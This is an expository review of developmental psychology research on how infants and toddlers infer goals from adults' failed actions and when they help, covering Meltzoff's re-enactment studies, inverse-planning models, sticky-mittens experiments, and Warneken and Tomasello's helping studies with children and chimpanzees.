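This finding is hard to explain if toddlers need to see a person trying, but the films still included hints of an agent. Each opened with a still picture of the objects lying between an adult's hands. A stick that moves by itself and repeatedly misses a button may also seem to have a goal, since infants attribute goals to animated shapes.

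The dumbbell was an exception. In the edited film of the failed attempt, it rose from the table and moved through the air in one piece, and nothing showed that it had two parts. None of the ten children pulled it apart as their first action, though four did within 20 seconds. The dumbbell was also the only object Meltzoff used with his machine, so many more children might have completed the act if the machine had instead let beads fall from the rim of a cylinder.

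Yet the dumbbell is also the hardest of the five objects for the emulation account to explain. Its movement reveals very little, and most of Meltzoff's toddlers pulled it apart after seeing a person struggle with it. They must have learned something from the person, even if it was only to pull.

### Other ages and other tests

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, had repeated Meltzoff's test before the dispute began. After watching an adult's failed attempts, 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts, but 12-month-olds seldom completed them. The 18-month-olds did worse when they saw only the finished result than when they saw an adult fail, which counts against the idea that learning about results is enough to explain their success. Huang and colleagues reply that the children who saw only the result never saw the objects in their starting position, so they had less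 to learn from than the children in London.

The failure of the 12-month-olds is consistent with both explanations. Infants of 10 months can recognise the goal of a failed reach, but bringing two objects together is a more complicated goal, and Meltzoff expected children to understand it later than a simple action on one object. Emulation could also improve over the same months, as children become more skilled with objects.

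If the test measures intention reading, children who are old enough to read intentions should do better after failed attempts than after a hidden action. In *Preschoolers' behavioural reenactment of "failed attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2006) tested this with 80 children aged about 31 and 41 months, ages at which other research had already shown some understanding of people's intentions. The younger children did the intended act first in 65% of trials after failed attempts and 44% after a hidden action. For the older children, the figures were 52% and 58%. With both ages combined, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two conditions.

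If children who can read intentions show the same pattern, it cannot be used as evidence that younger children are unable to. The 41-month-olds also copied the adult's failure in 34% of their first actions, compared with 10% at 31 months. A three-year-old who drops a loop beside a prong may understand what the adult was trying to do and have decided to copy him exactly. Huang and colleagues think it likely that even infants are beginning to read intentions, and that both intention reading and emulation affect what children do in this test.

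Studies using video have produced conflicting results. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* (Pace, 2012), 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed acts that they had watched an adult perform on screen. Huang and Charman's younger children completed such acts more than half the time when the adult had been edited out. Huang and Charman did not show a failed attempt with the adult left in, so it is unclear whether seeing a person on screen makes the task harder or the two studies differed in some other way. The more successful children in Pace's study tended to share more attention with the experimenter while they watched, which hints that watching with another person makes a difference.

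Meltzoff's position has changed little. In a later handbook chapter, he and Williamson state that the procedure shows that infants infer unfulfilled goals from people's intentional actions.

### What would settle the dispute

Meltzoff's controls do not settle whether toddlers infer the goal from the adult's effort, work out which objects go together by watching them move, or do both. With the dumbbell, they may also be copying the pull.

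An experiment could separate emulation from intention reading by keeping the objects' movement the same and changing only what the adult intends. Suppose the beads hit the rim of the cylinder and fall outside. In one version, the adult watches the cylinder while lowering the beads towards it. In the other, he is reaching for a cup and the beads in his hand catch the rim by accident. If toddlers rely on emulation, they should put the beads in the cylinder equally often in both versions. If they read the adult's intention, they should do so more often in the first.

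Two existing results bear on whether toddlers read an adult's intention. If the robot moved the beads in the same way with and without eye contact, emulation does not easily explain why eye contact mattered, though it may simply have made the children pay more attention. Huang and Charman describe a 1998 experiment by Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, in which an adult performed two actions on an object, saying "There!" after one and "Whoops!" after the other. Infants of around 16 months tended to copy the action marked as deliberate, although both actions had produced the same outcome. So toddlers seem sensitive to whether an adult meant to do something, but it is still uncertain how much they rely on this when they complete a failed attempt. A high score in Meltzoff's test should therefore not count as proof of intention reading on its own.

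### Finishing an action and helping someone

In Meltzoff's procedure, the adult puts the dumbbell in front of the child and may say that it is the child's turn. The adult does not ask for it back, and nothing suggests that he still needs it pulled apart.

Meltzoff noticed that children whose own hands slipped off the dumbbell immediately pulled harder, and that they stopped once it came apart. They clearly wanted to separate it. They may have wanted to do this for the adult's sake, or simply because it looked interesting. They would have pulled and stopped in the same way for either reason.

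To tell whether a child wants to help the adult or only to pull the dumbbell apart, a researcher would have to give the adult a need that lasts after the dumbbell is apart, such as needing one of its cubes to finish a tower. A child who wanted to help should then pull the dumbbell apart and hand him a cube, while a child who wanted only to pull it apart could keep both halves, or put them back together and start again.

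## How a goal can be worked out from a failed action

A toddler who works out an adult's goal from a failed attempt must be assuming something about how people act, because the same movement could serve many goals. Psychologists disagree about what that assumption is. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants expect people to act efficiently. Other researchers have added that infants expect people to put more effort into getting things they want more. Andrew Meltzoff, Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville have emphasised infants' own experience of acting. These ideas are partly compatible, since an infant could learn from their own reaching and still expect other people to reach efficiently. The main dispute is whether infants need experience of acting before they can recognise a goal at all.

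### Expecting people to act efficiently

The efficiency assumption is the expectation that an agent takes the least costly available route to its goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, explains how an infant could use it. The infant relates what the agent does to the physical surroundings and to an end state, and the three fit together only if the action is an efficient way to reach that end state in those surroundings. An infant who knows two of them can fill in the third. When the goal is the missing piece, the reasoning goes like this:

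1. The infant sees an agent's movement and its surroundings, but not the outcome the agent is aiming for.
2. The infant assumes that the agent is moving efficiently towards some outcome.
3. Only a few outcomes would make this movement efficient in these surroundings.
4. The infant therefore takes one of those outcomes to be the goal.

Csibra gives the example of pulling the cork out of a wine bottle, which makes sense as a way to get at the wine unless the bottle is empty. He argues that infants can reason like this without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone, because a goal can simply be the outcome that makes sense of an action.

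Gergely, Csibra and colleagues tested the assumption in 1995 by showing infants an animated ball that jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. They then removed the obstacle. Twelve-month-olds, and 9-month-olds in a later study, looked longer when the ball made the same jump than when it went straight across. In a control condition, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served a purpose. Infants who watched that version did not look longer at the jump.

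Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that infants could pass such tests just by noticing abnormal behaviour, since agents rarely take detours for no reason. The control condition only partly answers this objection, because infants in it had watched the ball jump over nothing many times and may have come to regard that as normal for this ball. To pass the detour tests, infants must relate a path to the obstacles around it. They may also see the path as a means to an end, but the results can be explained without assuming this.

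Another of Csibra's experiments comes closer to a failed attempt. Twelve-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large ball went around them and followed it off the screen without catching it. When the gap was later wide enough for both, infants looked longer if the large ball still went around. Other infants saw what happened after the balls left the screen. The small ball stopped, and these infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. They had seen neither ending before, so they must have had some expectation about where the chase was heading. That expectation could have been fairly simple, such as that a follower stays close to what it follows.

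The efficiency assumption also predicts which actions infants should copy. In *Imitation and Other Minds*, Meltzoff (2005) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch a box with his forehead. A week later, 67% of them did the same, compared with none of the infants who had not seen it. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király added a version in which the adult's hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders. According to Schwier and colleagues, 69% of infants used their heads when the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did when her hands had been occupied. Infants seemed to assume that the busy adult used her forehead because it was her best option, and they used their own free hands instead. Psychologists call this rational imitation.

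Critics have offered simpler explanations. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants need to prop themselves up on their hands to lean that far forward, so they can more easily copy an adult whose hands are on the table. Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket distracted infants from what the adult did with her head.

Schwier and colleagues had already used a task that avoids both problems. An adult walked a toy dog up to a house and made it jump in through the chimney. Half of the 12-month-olds saw that the door was locked, and the other half saw that it was open. The door was always open when the infants took their turns. Of the 16 infants who had seen an open door, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen a locked one.

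This evidence is modest because the difference appeared only on the second of two turns, most infants in both groups also used the door, and the researchers excluded 15 other infants for fussiness or lack of interest. A door that changes from locked to open may also attract more attention than one that was open all along. Schwier and colleagues conclude that infants understand why the adult chose the chimney, while Gergely and Csibra think infants only judge whether the action was efficient. Both interpretations predict the same copying, so the result cannot show which is correct.

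### Weighing rewards against costs

The efficiency assumption can tell an infant what a person is after, but not how much the person wants it. The naive utility calculus is a proposal about how people work out both. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, break it down into three assumptions. An observer assumes that agents choose the action with the highest utility, that utility is reward minus cost, and that the cost of an action depends on both the agent and the situation. In symbols:

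U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here A is an action and S is the state of affairs it brings about. R(S) is the reward, or how much the agent values that state. C(A) is the cost of the action, such as the effort it takes, and U is the utility, which is the reward minus the cost. If a woman climbs a fence to get a ball, an observer can infer that she values the ball more than she minds the climb. If she won't climb a higher fence for it, the observer also learns roughly how much effort she is willing to make to get it.

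The researchers tested whether 10-month-olds reason this way. Infants watched an animated character approach two targets at different times. For one target, it jumped a low barrier but refused to jump a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. It therefore reached both targets equally often and refused both equally often. The two targets then appeared together with nothing in the way, and the character chose one. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps. The table shows how long infants looked at each choice.

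| What made the targets costly to reach | Infants | Character chose the target it had done less for | Character chose the target it had done more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had done less for. No single visible feature explains all of these results. The ramp experiment controlled for how far and how fast the character moved, and in the gap experiment the character did not have to climb higher for the target it valued more. The researchers compared several computer models, and only one with general notions of cost and reward could account for both these results and earlier findings.

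To produce these results, infants must rank an agent's goals by what the agent is willing to go through to reach them, but they need not subtract an action's difficulty from its reward. A rule of thumb, such as that agents like whatever they take trouble over, would be enough for these scenes. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether infants think of how hard an action is in terms of felt effort or physical work, and whether they would count mental effort or risk.

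### Working backwards from an action to a goal

Planning starts with what a person wants and ends with what the person does. An observer has to go in the opposite direction. Inverse planning means inferring a goal by asking which goal would have made the observed action a sensible choice. It uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

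P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely the observer thought a goal was before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. P(goal | action) is how likely the goal is after the observer sees the action. The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

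Costs and rewards affect P(action | goal). A person is more likely to choose an action the higher its reward minus its cost, and one common way to write this is:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × (R − C))

R is the reward a person with this goal can expect from the action, and C is the action's cost. The exponential function, exp, turns the difference between them into a positive number that grows as the difference grows. β (beta) measures how reliably people choose the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they almost always choose the best option. At values in between, they sometimes choose badly, so a slightly clumsy plan does not rule out a goal.

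In an invented example, a man sits in front of a ball and a bear and stretches his arm straight towards the ball but does not touch it. Before he reaches, an observer considers him equally likely to want the ball, the bear or neither. The chance that he would reach towards the ball is 0.6 if he wants the ball, 0.1 if he wants the bear and 0.2 if he wants neither.

| Possible goal | Probability beforehand | Chance of this reach | Product | Probability after one reach | Probability after three |
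|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Bear | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.11 | Below 0.01 |
| No object | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.3, so after one reach the probability that he wants the ball is 0.2 divided by 0.3, or 0.67. After three reaches, the observer multiplies by 0.6 three times for the ball, by 0.1 three times for the bear and by 0.2 three times for no object, and the probability that he wants the ball rises to 0.96. This assumes that the reaches are independent, meaning that, given his goal, one reach doesn't change the probability of another. But if he is exercising a stiff shoulder, he will probably stretch the same way every time, and the observer learns little more from three stretches than from one.

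The calculation does not use the fact that he failed to get the ball, so an observer can learn his goal as well from a failed reach as from a successful one, as long as the failure is not surprising.

A failure counts against a goal only when the person should have succeeded. Now suppose that the ball was so close that a man who wanted it would miss only one time in ten. The observer has to count the miss as evidence by multiplying the ball's product by 0.1. The other products stay the same if the man would certainly not have touched the ball while wanting something else, so the probability that he wants the ball falls to 0.17. If the ball was so far away that he would miss nine times in ten, the probability is 0.64, almost the same as before.

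An indirect reach also weakens the inference, unless something is in the way. Suppose the man's arm swings towards the ball in a high arc. If there is a barrier in front of the ball, the arc is the route that takes the least effort, so the chance of his reaching this way if he wants the ball can stay at 0.6. Without a barrier, the arc takes more effort than a straight reach and gains him nothing, so that chance might drop to 0.1. If he wants the bear or nothing at all, he has no particular reason to avoid an arc, so the chances of this movement can stay at 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Without a barrier, the probability that he wants the ball is therefore 0.25, lower than before he moved.

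Inverse planning describes which conclusion the evidence supports. Infants might reach much the same conclusion with cruder methods, so a good match between the model and their looking times does not mean that they calculate probabilities. The model also does not specify where infants' expectations come from. Infants could be born with them, or learn them by watching other people or by acting themselves.

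### Learning about others from one's own actions

Meltzoff's "like me" account is an answer to that question, and he presents it as a sequence:

1. Newborns copy some of the actions they see, so infants can match other people's actions to their own from birth.
2. As infants act, they learn which wants and feelings go with which movements. An infant who strains towards a toy experiences the wish for it, the effort and the facial expression together.
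3. When infants see someone act as they have acted, they attribute to that person the state of mind that went with the action in their own case.

On this account, an infant who has often tried and failed to get a toy could recognise an adult's struggle without seeing the adult succeed. The account starts from the claim that newborns imitate, which researchers dispute. Woodward and Sommerville argue that infants learn what reaching is for by reaching, a position that does not depend on newborn imitation.

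Some evidence suggests that infants' own skills affect how well they understand other people's goals. Sommerville and Woodward found in 2005 that 10-month-olds who were good at pulling a cloth to get a toy on it were more likely to recognise that another person pulling a cloth was after the toy. But such correlations could arise because some infants are more advanced in general. I-LABS's *New research on babies' understanding of others' motor actions* describes a more direct test, in which infants had a harder time understanding another person's grasp when researchers temporarily stopped them from using their own hands. The restraint may also have distracted them, though.

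Researchers can also give infants new experience and see what changes. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 3-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and pick up objects, Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys by touching them. After 200 seconds of practice, the infants took Woodward's test with the two toys that swap places. They looked longer when the hand went to the other toy, while infants who had not yet used the mittens showed no difference. Gerson and Woodward later found the same effect in infants who had used the mittens, but not in infants who had only watched someone else use them.

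Chung and Filippi (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, extended this approach to tools. They taught 9-month-olds to pull in a distant toy with a cane, either before or after testing whether the infants understood another person's actions with a cane. Infants who had the lesson first did better on the test, especially if they had started with weaker problem-solving skills. The lesson gave them practice using a cane, but it also let them see what a cane does.

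### What the sticky mittens teach

van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies that followed the first use of the mittens in 2002. They found only weak evidence that the mittens improve infants' reaching, but consistent evidence that they improve infants' understanding of other people's actions. They count six independent studies in favour of the effect on understanding. One of these, however, is an experiment by Liu, Brooks and Spelke in which no infant wore mittens.

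Before writing the review, the two researchers had also run a reaching experiment with other colleagues but had not yet analysed the results. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) assigned 96 Swedish 3-month-olds to two weeks of practice with the mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move toys, or no training. Reaches rose from 83 to 124 in the mittens group and from 84 to 133 in the untrained group, so the training did not seem to help. This weakens the idea that a little practice with mittens makes infants better at reaching. It does not contradict the findings about understanding, which the paper does not cover, because an infant could learn something about reaching from the mittens without reaching any better afterwards.

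It is unclear what infants learn from the mittens, partly because the learning transfers in odd ways. In some studies, infants seemed to understand another person's reach only if that person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys. Yet in a 2013 study by Skerry, Carey and Spelke, infants who had practised simple direct contact later looked longer when a person reached in a needless arc. Their training had included no barrier, so they probably already knew something about efficient reaching.

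Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, suggest that the mittens make it easier to see how a hand affects an object. Infants can't see the force of a grip or the weight of a ball, so they may find it puzzling that a hand can lift things. With the mittens, a hand can pick up a ball just by touching it. If this is right, infants who have never worn the mittens should also expect efficient reaching when the effect of a touch is obvious.

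To test this, the researchers showed untrained 3-month-olds a woman reaching over a barrier to a ball, then removed the barrier. When she had picked the ball up with a gloved hand, infants looked about equally at a straight reach and a needless arc. When the ball lit up at her touch, they looked longer at the arc (15.4 seconds compared with 12.4). They did not look longer at the arc if the barrier had been out of her way all along, or if the ball lit up half a second after her hand had stopped two centimetres short of it. The researchers repeated the comparison between touching and stopping short with 52 more infants and found the same pattern.

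These results count strongly against the view that infants must reach for things themselves before they can understand reaching at all. They do not prove that 3-month-olds expect people to be efficient, because, as Liu, Brooks and Spelke acknowledge, infants may simply notice that an object has disappeared from the path the hand is following. Liu (2021) suggests that without experience of reaching, 3-month-olds are unsure whether a reach is an intentional action that makes things happen.

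Even researchers who stress infants' own experience have become less confident that practice itself is what matters. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, conclude that experience of acting affects how infants perceive actions, but not necessarily because infants draw on a stored memory of the movement. They cite a reanalysis by Liu and Almeida, which suggests that clear goals and striking effects explain more of the mittens' benefit than motor experience does. Acting may be a particularly good way for infants to learn what actions do, but not the only way.

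### What infants expect before they can reach

Woo and colleagues asked whether 3-month-olds fail Woodward's test because they do not understand goals or because the test is ambiguous. A hand that always reaches to a bear on the left could be reaching for the bear or for the left side. Adults assume the goal is the bear, but an infant without that expectation has no reason to favor either goal. In the formula, the two goals start with the same P(goal) and predict the reach equally well, so they should stay equally probable however often the infant watches.

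The researchers therefore varied what the infants saw. None of the infants were trained, and the objects always lit up when the actor touched one. The table shows how long the infants then looked when the actor's hand went to a different object or a different place.

| What infants had seen repeatedly | A different object | A different place |
|---|---|---|
| A reach to one object in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
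| Reaches to one object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Reaches to two objects in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| The same, but with the actor sitting elsewhere in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
| A limp hand falling on one object in two places | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

When the actor followed one object around, infants expected him to go to that object. When he kept returning to one place, they expected him to go there, even if he had to take a new path. When the evidence fitted both goals, they had no expectation about which he would choose.

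The limp hand is a control because it touched the object and lit it up just as the reaching hand had. Infants were therefore not just remembering which object lit up. But the actor also looked away and used the back of his hand, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

The findings imply that 3-month-olds can distinguish a deliberate reach from a limp movement and quickly learn what a particular person's reaches have in common. Woo and colleagues go further, arguing that infants have an abstract idea of a goal before they know which goals are common. The data fit that view, but also a simpler ability to track what stays the same across a person's deliberate movements. Either way, infants' own reaching may still matter later, because it could teach them that people usually reach for objects.

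### Allowing for failure

None of the reaches in Woo and colleagues' experiments failed, so an infant could pass every test and still not understand a reach that misses its object.

If infants applied the efficiency assumption strictly, they would misread many failures. The most efficient way to end up with a hand just short of a ball is to put it there, so an infant who expected perfect efficiency should conclude that the person wanted their hand in mid-air. To infer that the person wanted the ball, the infant also has to assume that people sometimes miss, and that they are more likely to want an object than an empty spot beside it. If infants learn only after 3 months that people are more likely to want objects, that may partly explain why they understand successful reaches before failed ones. Csibra suggests that Meltzoff's test poses another difficulty because children have to replace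 the outcome they saw with one they inferred.

The 10-month-olds who recognised the goal of a failed reach over a barrier must have somehow allowed for a miss. It is less clear whether infants consider how likely a miss was. The Harvard Gazette (2017) listed this among the next questions after the experiments on effort and value, in which the character either reached its target or declined to try.

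An infant who considered how much effort an action takes could learn how strongly a person wants something as well as what they want. Someone who keeps pulling at a toy that will not come apart probably would not continue unless they wanted it apart quite badly.

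## How toddlers help when an adult is struggling

A toddler can understand what an adult is trying to do without helping. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello measured how often toddlers help. They put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations in which a man the children had just met ran into a practical problem.

In each task, the man could not reach something, met a physical obstacle, got the wrong result or used the wrong means. Each task had a control version without the problem. In the marker task, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, while in the control version he threw it on the floor and didn't reach for it. In the cabinet task, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet because his hands were full of magazines. In the control version, he bumped into them while lifting the magazines towards the top of the cabinet. In the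 book task, a book slipped off a stack as he tried to add it, while in the control version he put it next to the stack.

In the flap task, a spoon falls through a small hole in a box, and a man tries to get it out through the hole, unaware that the box has a flap in its side. The child knows about the flap, having already had a chance to lift it. In the control version, the man throws the spoon into the box on purpose.

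For the first ten seconds after each mishap, the man looked only at the object. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and for the last ten he also named the problem, for instance by saying "My marker!" He never asked for help, and never praised or rewarded a child who gave it. Each child saw five tasks with the problem and the other five in their control versions, so the comparison for each task was between two groups of 12 children.

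In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing more often when the man had a problem. Of the 24 children, 22 helped in at least one task. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or spoken.

The figure of 22 out of 24 is a lenient measure, because it counts any child who helped at least once across five tasks, some with several trials. The children's speed is more informative, because a child who acts within ten seconds cannot be responding to a pleading look or a remark. The control trials lasted only 20 seconds, compared with 30 for the others, but this flaw probably had little effect on the results because most children helped too quickly to need the extra time.

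The control version of the marker task removes the reach as well as the accident, so toddlers might hand over whatever an outstretched arm points at, without considering whether anything has gone wrong. That cannot explain the cabinet and book tasks, in which the man is not reaching for anything, though the book result is statistically one of the weaker ones. Even if toddlers never responded to need, ten comparisons at the usual significance threshold would have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, but chance is a poor explanation for six significant results.

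### The tasks in which toddlers did not help

In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave the six successful tasks to younger children. The table shows the results for both ages. "Helped" means children did the helpful thing more often than in the control version.

| Kind of problem | What the adult could not do | 18 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Pick up a dropped marker | Helped | Helped |
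| Out of reach | Pick up a dropped clothespin | Helped | Helped |
| Out of reach | Get paper balls from the child's side of a table | Helped | Helped |
| Out of reach | Get his cap | No difference | Not tested |
| Physical obstacle | Open a cabinet with his hands full | Helped | No difference |
| Physical obstacle | Sit on a chair that had a bottle on it | No difference | Not tested |
| Wrong result | Add a book to a stack | Helped | No difference |
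| Wrong result | Add clips to a row on a board | No difference | Not tested |
| Wrong means | Get a spoon out of a box that had a flap | Helped | No difference |
| Wrong means | Get blocks out of a box without using a rake | No difference | Not tested |

*Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* (Bridgers and Gweon, 2018) suggests why 18-month-olds did no better in four of the tasks than in the control version. Children put the clips on the board in both versions, perhaps because a row with three clips left over looks unfinished whatever the man intends. In the chair and rake tasks, they may not have known what to do. They had never moved anything off the chair and had only watched the man use the rake, whereas they had been able to practise opening the cabinet and the flap. The cap was the man's own, so they may have been unsure whether they were allowed to touch it.

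Bridgers and Gweon describe these comparisons as speculative, and the explanation for the cap is the hardest to check. The researchers could also have missed a modest tendency to help with the cap, chair and rake, because they compared only how many of the 12 children in each group helped. Even if no child had acted in the control version, five of the 12 in the other group would have had to help for the difference to count as reliable.

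To help, a child has to work out the right means as well as the goal. Bridgers and Gweon describe an experiment in which the adult's goal stayed the same and only the right way to help changed. Two- and three-year-olds learned that a yellow button on a toy played music and a red one did nothing. A woman then tried to play music by pressing a button, but none played. If she had pressed the yellow button, her toy was evidently broken, and children brought her another. If she had pressed the red one, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button.

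### What 14-month-olds could not yet do

At 14 months, children helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something. Of the 24 children in Warneken and Tomasello's study, 18 helped at least once. They helped in 39% of the reaching trials, compared with 28% of all trials in which the adult had a problem. Those who helped took 6.9 seconds on average, nearly as quick as the older children, and in 71% of those cases they helped before the adult had looked at them.

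A second experimenter had let each child open the cabinet beforehand, so the children probably had the strength and skill to open its doors when they left them shut. In the flap task, some children made the same mistake as the adult and reached through the hole for the spoon. They seem to have understood that he wanted the spoon, but either did not think of the flap or were busy copying him.

A child might also take a reach as a request to hand something over. Warneken and Tomasello argue against this because the adult usually had not yet looked at the child or spoken. His grasping movement also differed from the open palm people use to ask for things, and in the paper ball task he was reaching with tongs. In three-quarters of their helpful acts, the children gave him the object without keeping it first, which suggests that they picked it up to give it to him. These points make the interpretation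 less likely, but a gesture can work as a request without a look or a word.

### Chimpanzees

Warneken and Tomasello had also given similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees aged three to four and a half. A caretaker who saw them every day played the struggling adult. Each chimpanzee had up to 13 chances to fetch something she was reaching for, and another 13 in the control version. When the caretaker needed the object, Alex fetched it five times, Annet nine times and Alexandra ten times. In the control version, Alexandra fetched it three times and the other two never did.

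The chimpanzees did not reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. They still did not help when the researchers added two tasks that made the problem more obvious and gave them more time to respond. Their upbringing may explain even their help with reaching, because people had rewarded them for handing over objects they already held, though not for fetching things out of reach.

A larger study avoided this close relationship with the tester. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) compared 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 36 German-speaking 18-month-olds. In the chimpanzee version, one experimenter pulled a stick out of another's hand and left it where only the chimpanzee could get it. In the infant version, one experimenter snatched another's pen and put it on a stool.

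The person who had lost the object then either reached for it or only looked at it. For half the participants in each case, the person also offered a reward in exchange, either banana for the chimpanzees or a toy block for a popular game for the infants. Each of the four resulting conditions had nine chimpanzees and nine infants, and every participant had ten trials. Participants should have helped more when a reward was offered if they were helping to get it, and more when the person was reaching if they were helping because of the person's goal.

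Both chimpanzees and infants helped more when the experimenter reached, but the reward did not increase helping in either species. When the experimenter reached, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), material rewards can even weaken young children's motivation to help. When nobody was there, the chimpanzees passed sticks through the bars in only 5 of 72 trials, so they were not doing it just because they liked to.

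The condition without reaching differed from the control in the earlier experiment, where the man threw the marker away and did not want it back. A person whose pen has just been snatched presumably wants it back whether or not she reaches for it. The study therefore shows that reaching prompts both species to help, but not that they can tell someone who needs help from someone who doesn't.

Warneken and colleagues then retested the 18 chimpanzees and 22 infants that had helped at least once, and made helping harder. The chimpanzees had to climb to a passage 2.5 metres up, and the infants had to clamber over obstacles. Both species kept helping without a reward, but they now helped about as often whether or not the person reached for the object. The researchers suspect that the chimpanzees and infants had learned earlier that the person wanted it. They may also have got into the habit of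 fetching it.

A third experiment tested whether chimpanzees help each other. One chimpanzee tried to enter a room containing food, but a chain held the door shut, and only a second chimpanzee in another room could release it. In the control version, the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain did not help. Nine chimpanzees acted as helpers. In their last two trials, they released the chain 89% of the time when it would help, compared with 39% in the control version. The helpers did not beg for the food afterwards.

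This conflicted with two earlier experiments in which chimpanzees had shown no interest in delivering food to others. Warneken and colleagues suggest that those chimpanzees were preoccupied with getting food for themselves, and that the other chimpanzee did nothing to show that it needed help. Food may also be a special case. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (2019) cites tests in which chimpanzees did not give one another high-energy fruits.

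In 2016, Tennie, Jensen and Call questioned whether chimpanzees in experiments like the one with the door mean to help. They gave chimpanzees a box of food to release, which let a partner get the food in one group and stopped the partner from getting it in another. The chimpanzees released the box regardless of the effect on the partner, which suggests that some apparent helping is only interest in the apparatus. In the door experiment, chimpanzees were more likely to release the chain when their partner approached the door. They may have noticed what the partner wanted, or the partner may just have drawn their attention to the door.

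Researchers also disagree about motives. Hepach (2019) reports that both children and chimpanzees helped a member of their own species, but asks whether they had the same reasons. There is fairly good evidence that chimpanzees respond to a human's reach, but much weaker evidence that they care whether the other individual succeeds.

### Why a reach is the easiest case

The 14-month-olds and the three human-raised chimpanzees helped reliably only when the adult was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a reach makes it easy to see both the goal and how to help. The arm points at a visible object, and the helper only has to finish what the adult has started. Infants can use a reach as a cue long before they can help, since 7-month-olds tend to choose a toy that someone has reached for without success.

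A man's goal is much less clear when he bumps into a cabinet. He may want to open it or to get round it, as Bridgers and Gweon point out. A child who realises that he wants it open must then pull the door, which the man is not doing himself.

In some tasks, an adult's reach shows what he wants but not how to help him. In the rake task, the child could see the blocks the man was reaching for but had to use a tool to get them, which 18-month-olds did not do reliably. The 14-month-olds also played a cooperative game in which an adult reached towards an opening for a toy. He could get it only if the child pushed a cylinder up from below and held it there. All 24 children managed to take a toy out when the adult did the pushing, but only eight managed to push for him, and they kept letting the cylinder drop. Pushing and holding is physically harder than handing over a pen, so this doesn't prove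 that the children had trouble working out how to help. Even when both the goal and the way to help were in plain view, as in the cap task, 18-month-olds did not help reliably.

Infants seem to help someone who is reaching whether or not the person looks sad, according to an earlier finding cited in *The effect of emotional communication on infants' distinct prosocial behaviors* (Walle, Reschke and colleagues, 2020). Emotion matters more when the need is less explicit. In the paper's own experiment, children aged 16 to 24 months gave more practical help when an adult reacted to a broken toy or an unfamiliar object with sadness than when she reacted with fear, anger, disgust or joy.

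### How often toddlers help in other studies

Other teams have found that many toddlers return out-of-reach objects, though often not much more than half do. The rates in the table are not strictly comparable because some are proportions of children and others are proportions of trials.

| Age | What the adult needed | How often children helped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | A clothespin, marker or paper ball | 39% of trials | Warneken and Tomasello |
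| 14 months | A pen or paper ball | About 30% of trials | Grossmann and colleagues |
| 18 months | A dropped pen | 52.5% of children | Paz and colleagues |
| 18 months | A lost ball | 52.5% of children | Paz and colleagues |
| 36 months | Scattered crayons | 59% of children | Paz and colleagues |
| 36 months | Lost keys | 45% of children | Paz and colleagues |

The second row comes from *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* (Grossmann, Missana and Krol, 2018), in which 64 children had six chances each to help and 24 never did. The 18-month-olds in Paz and colleagues' Israeli study helped somewhat less often than the children in the original experiment, who helped more than 60% of the time in three of the four reaching tasks. Paz and colleagues gave each child only one trial with the pen, and their experimenter never made eye contact.

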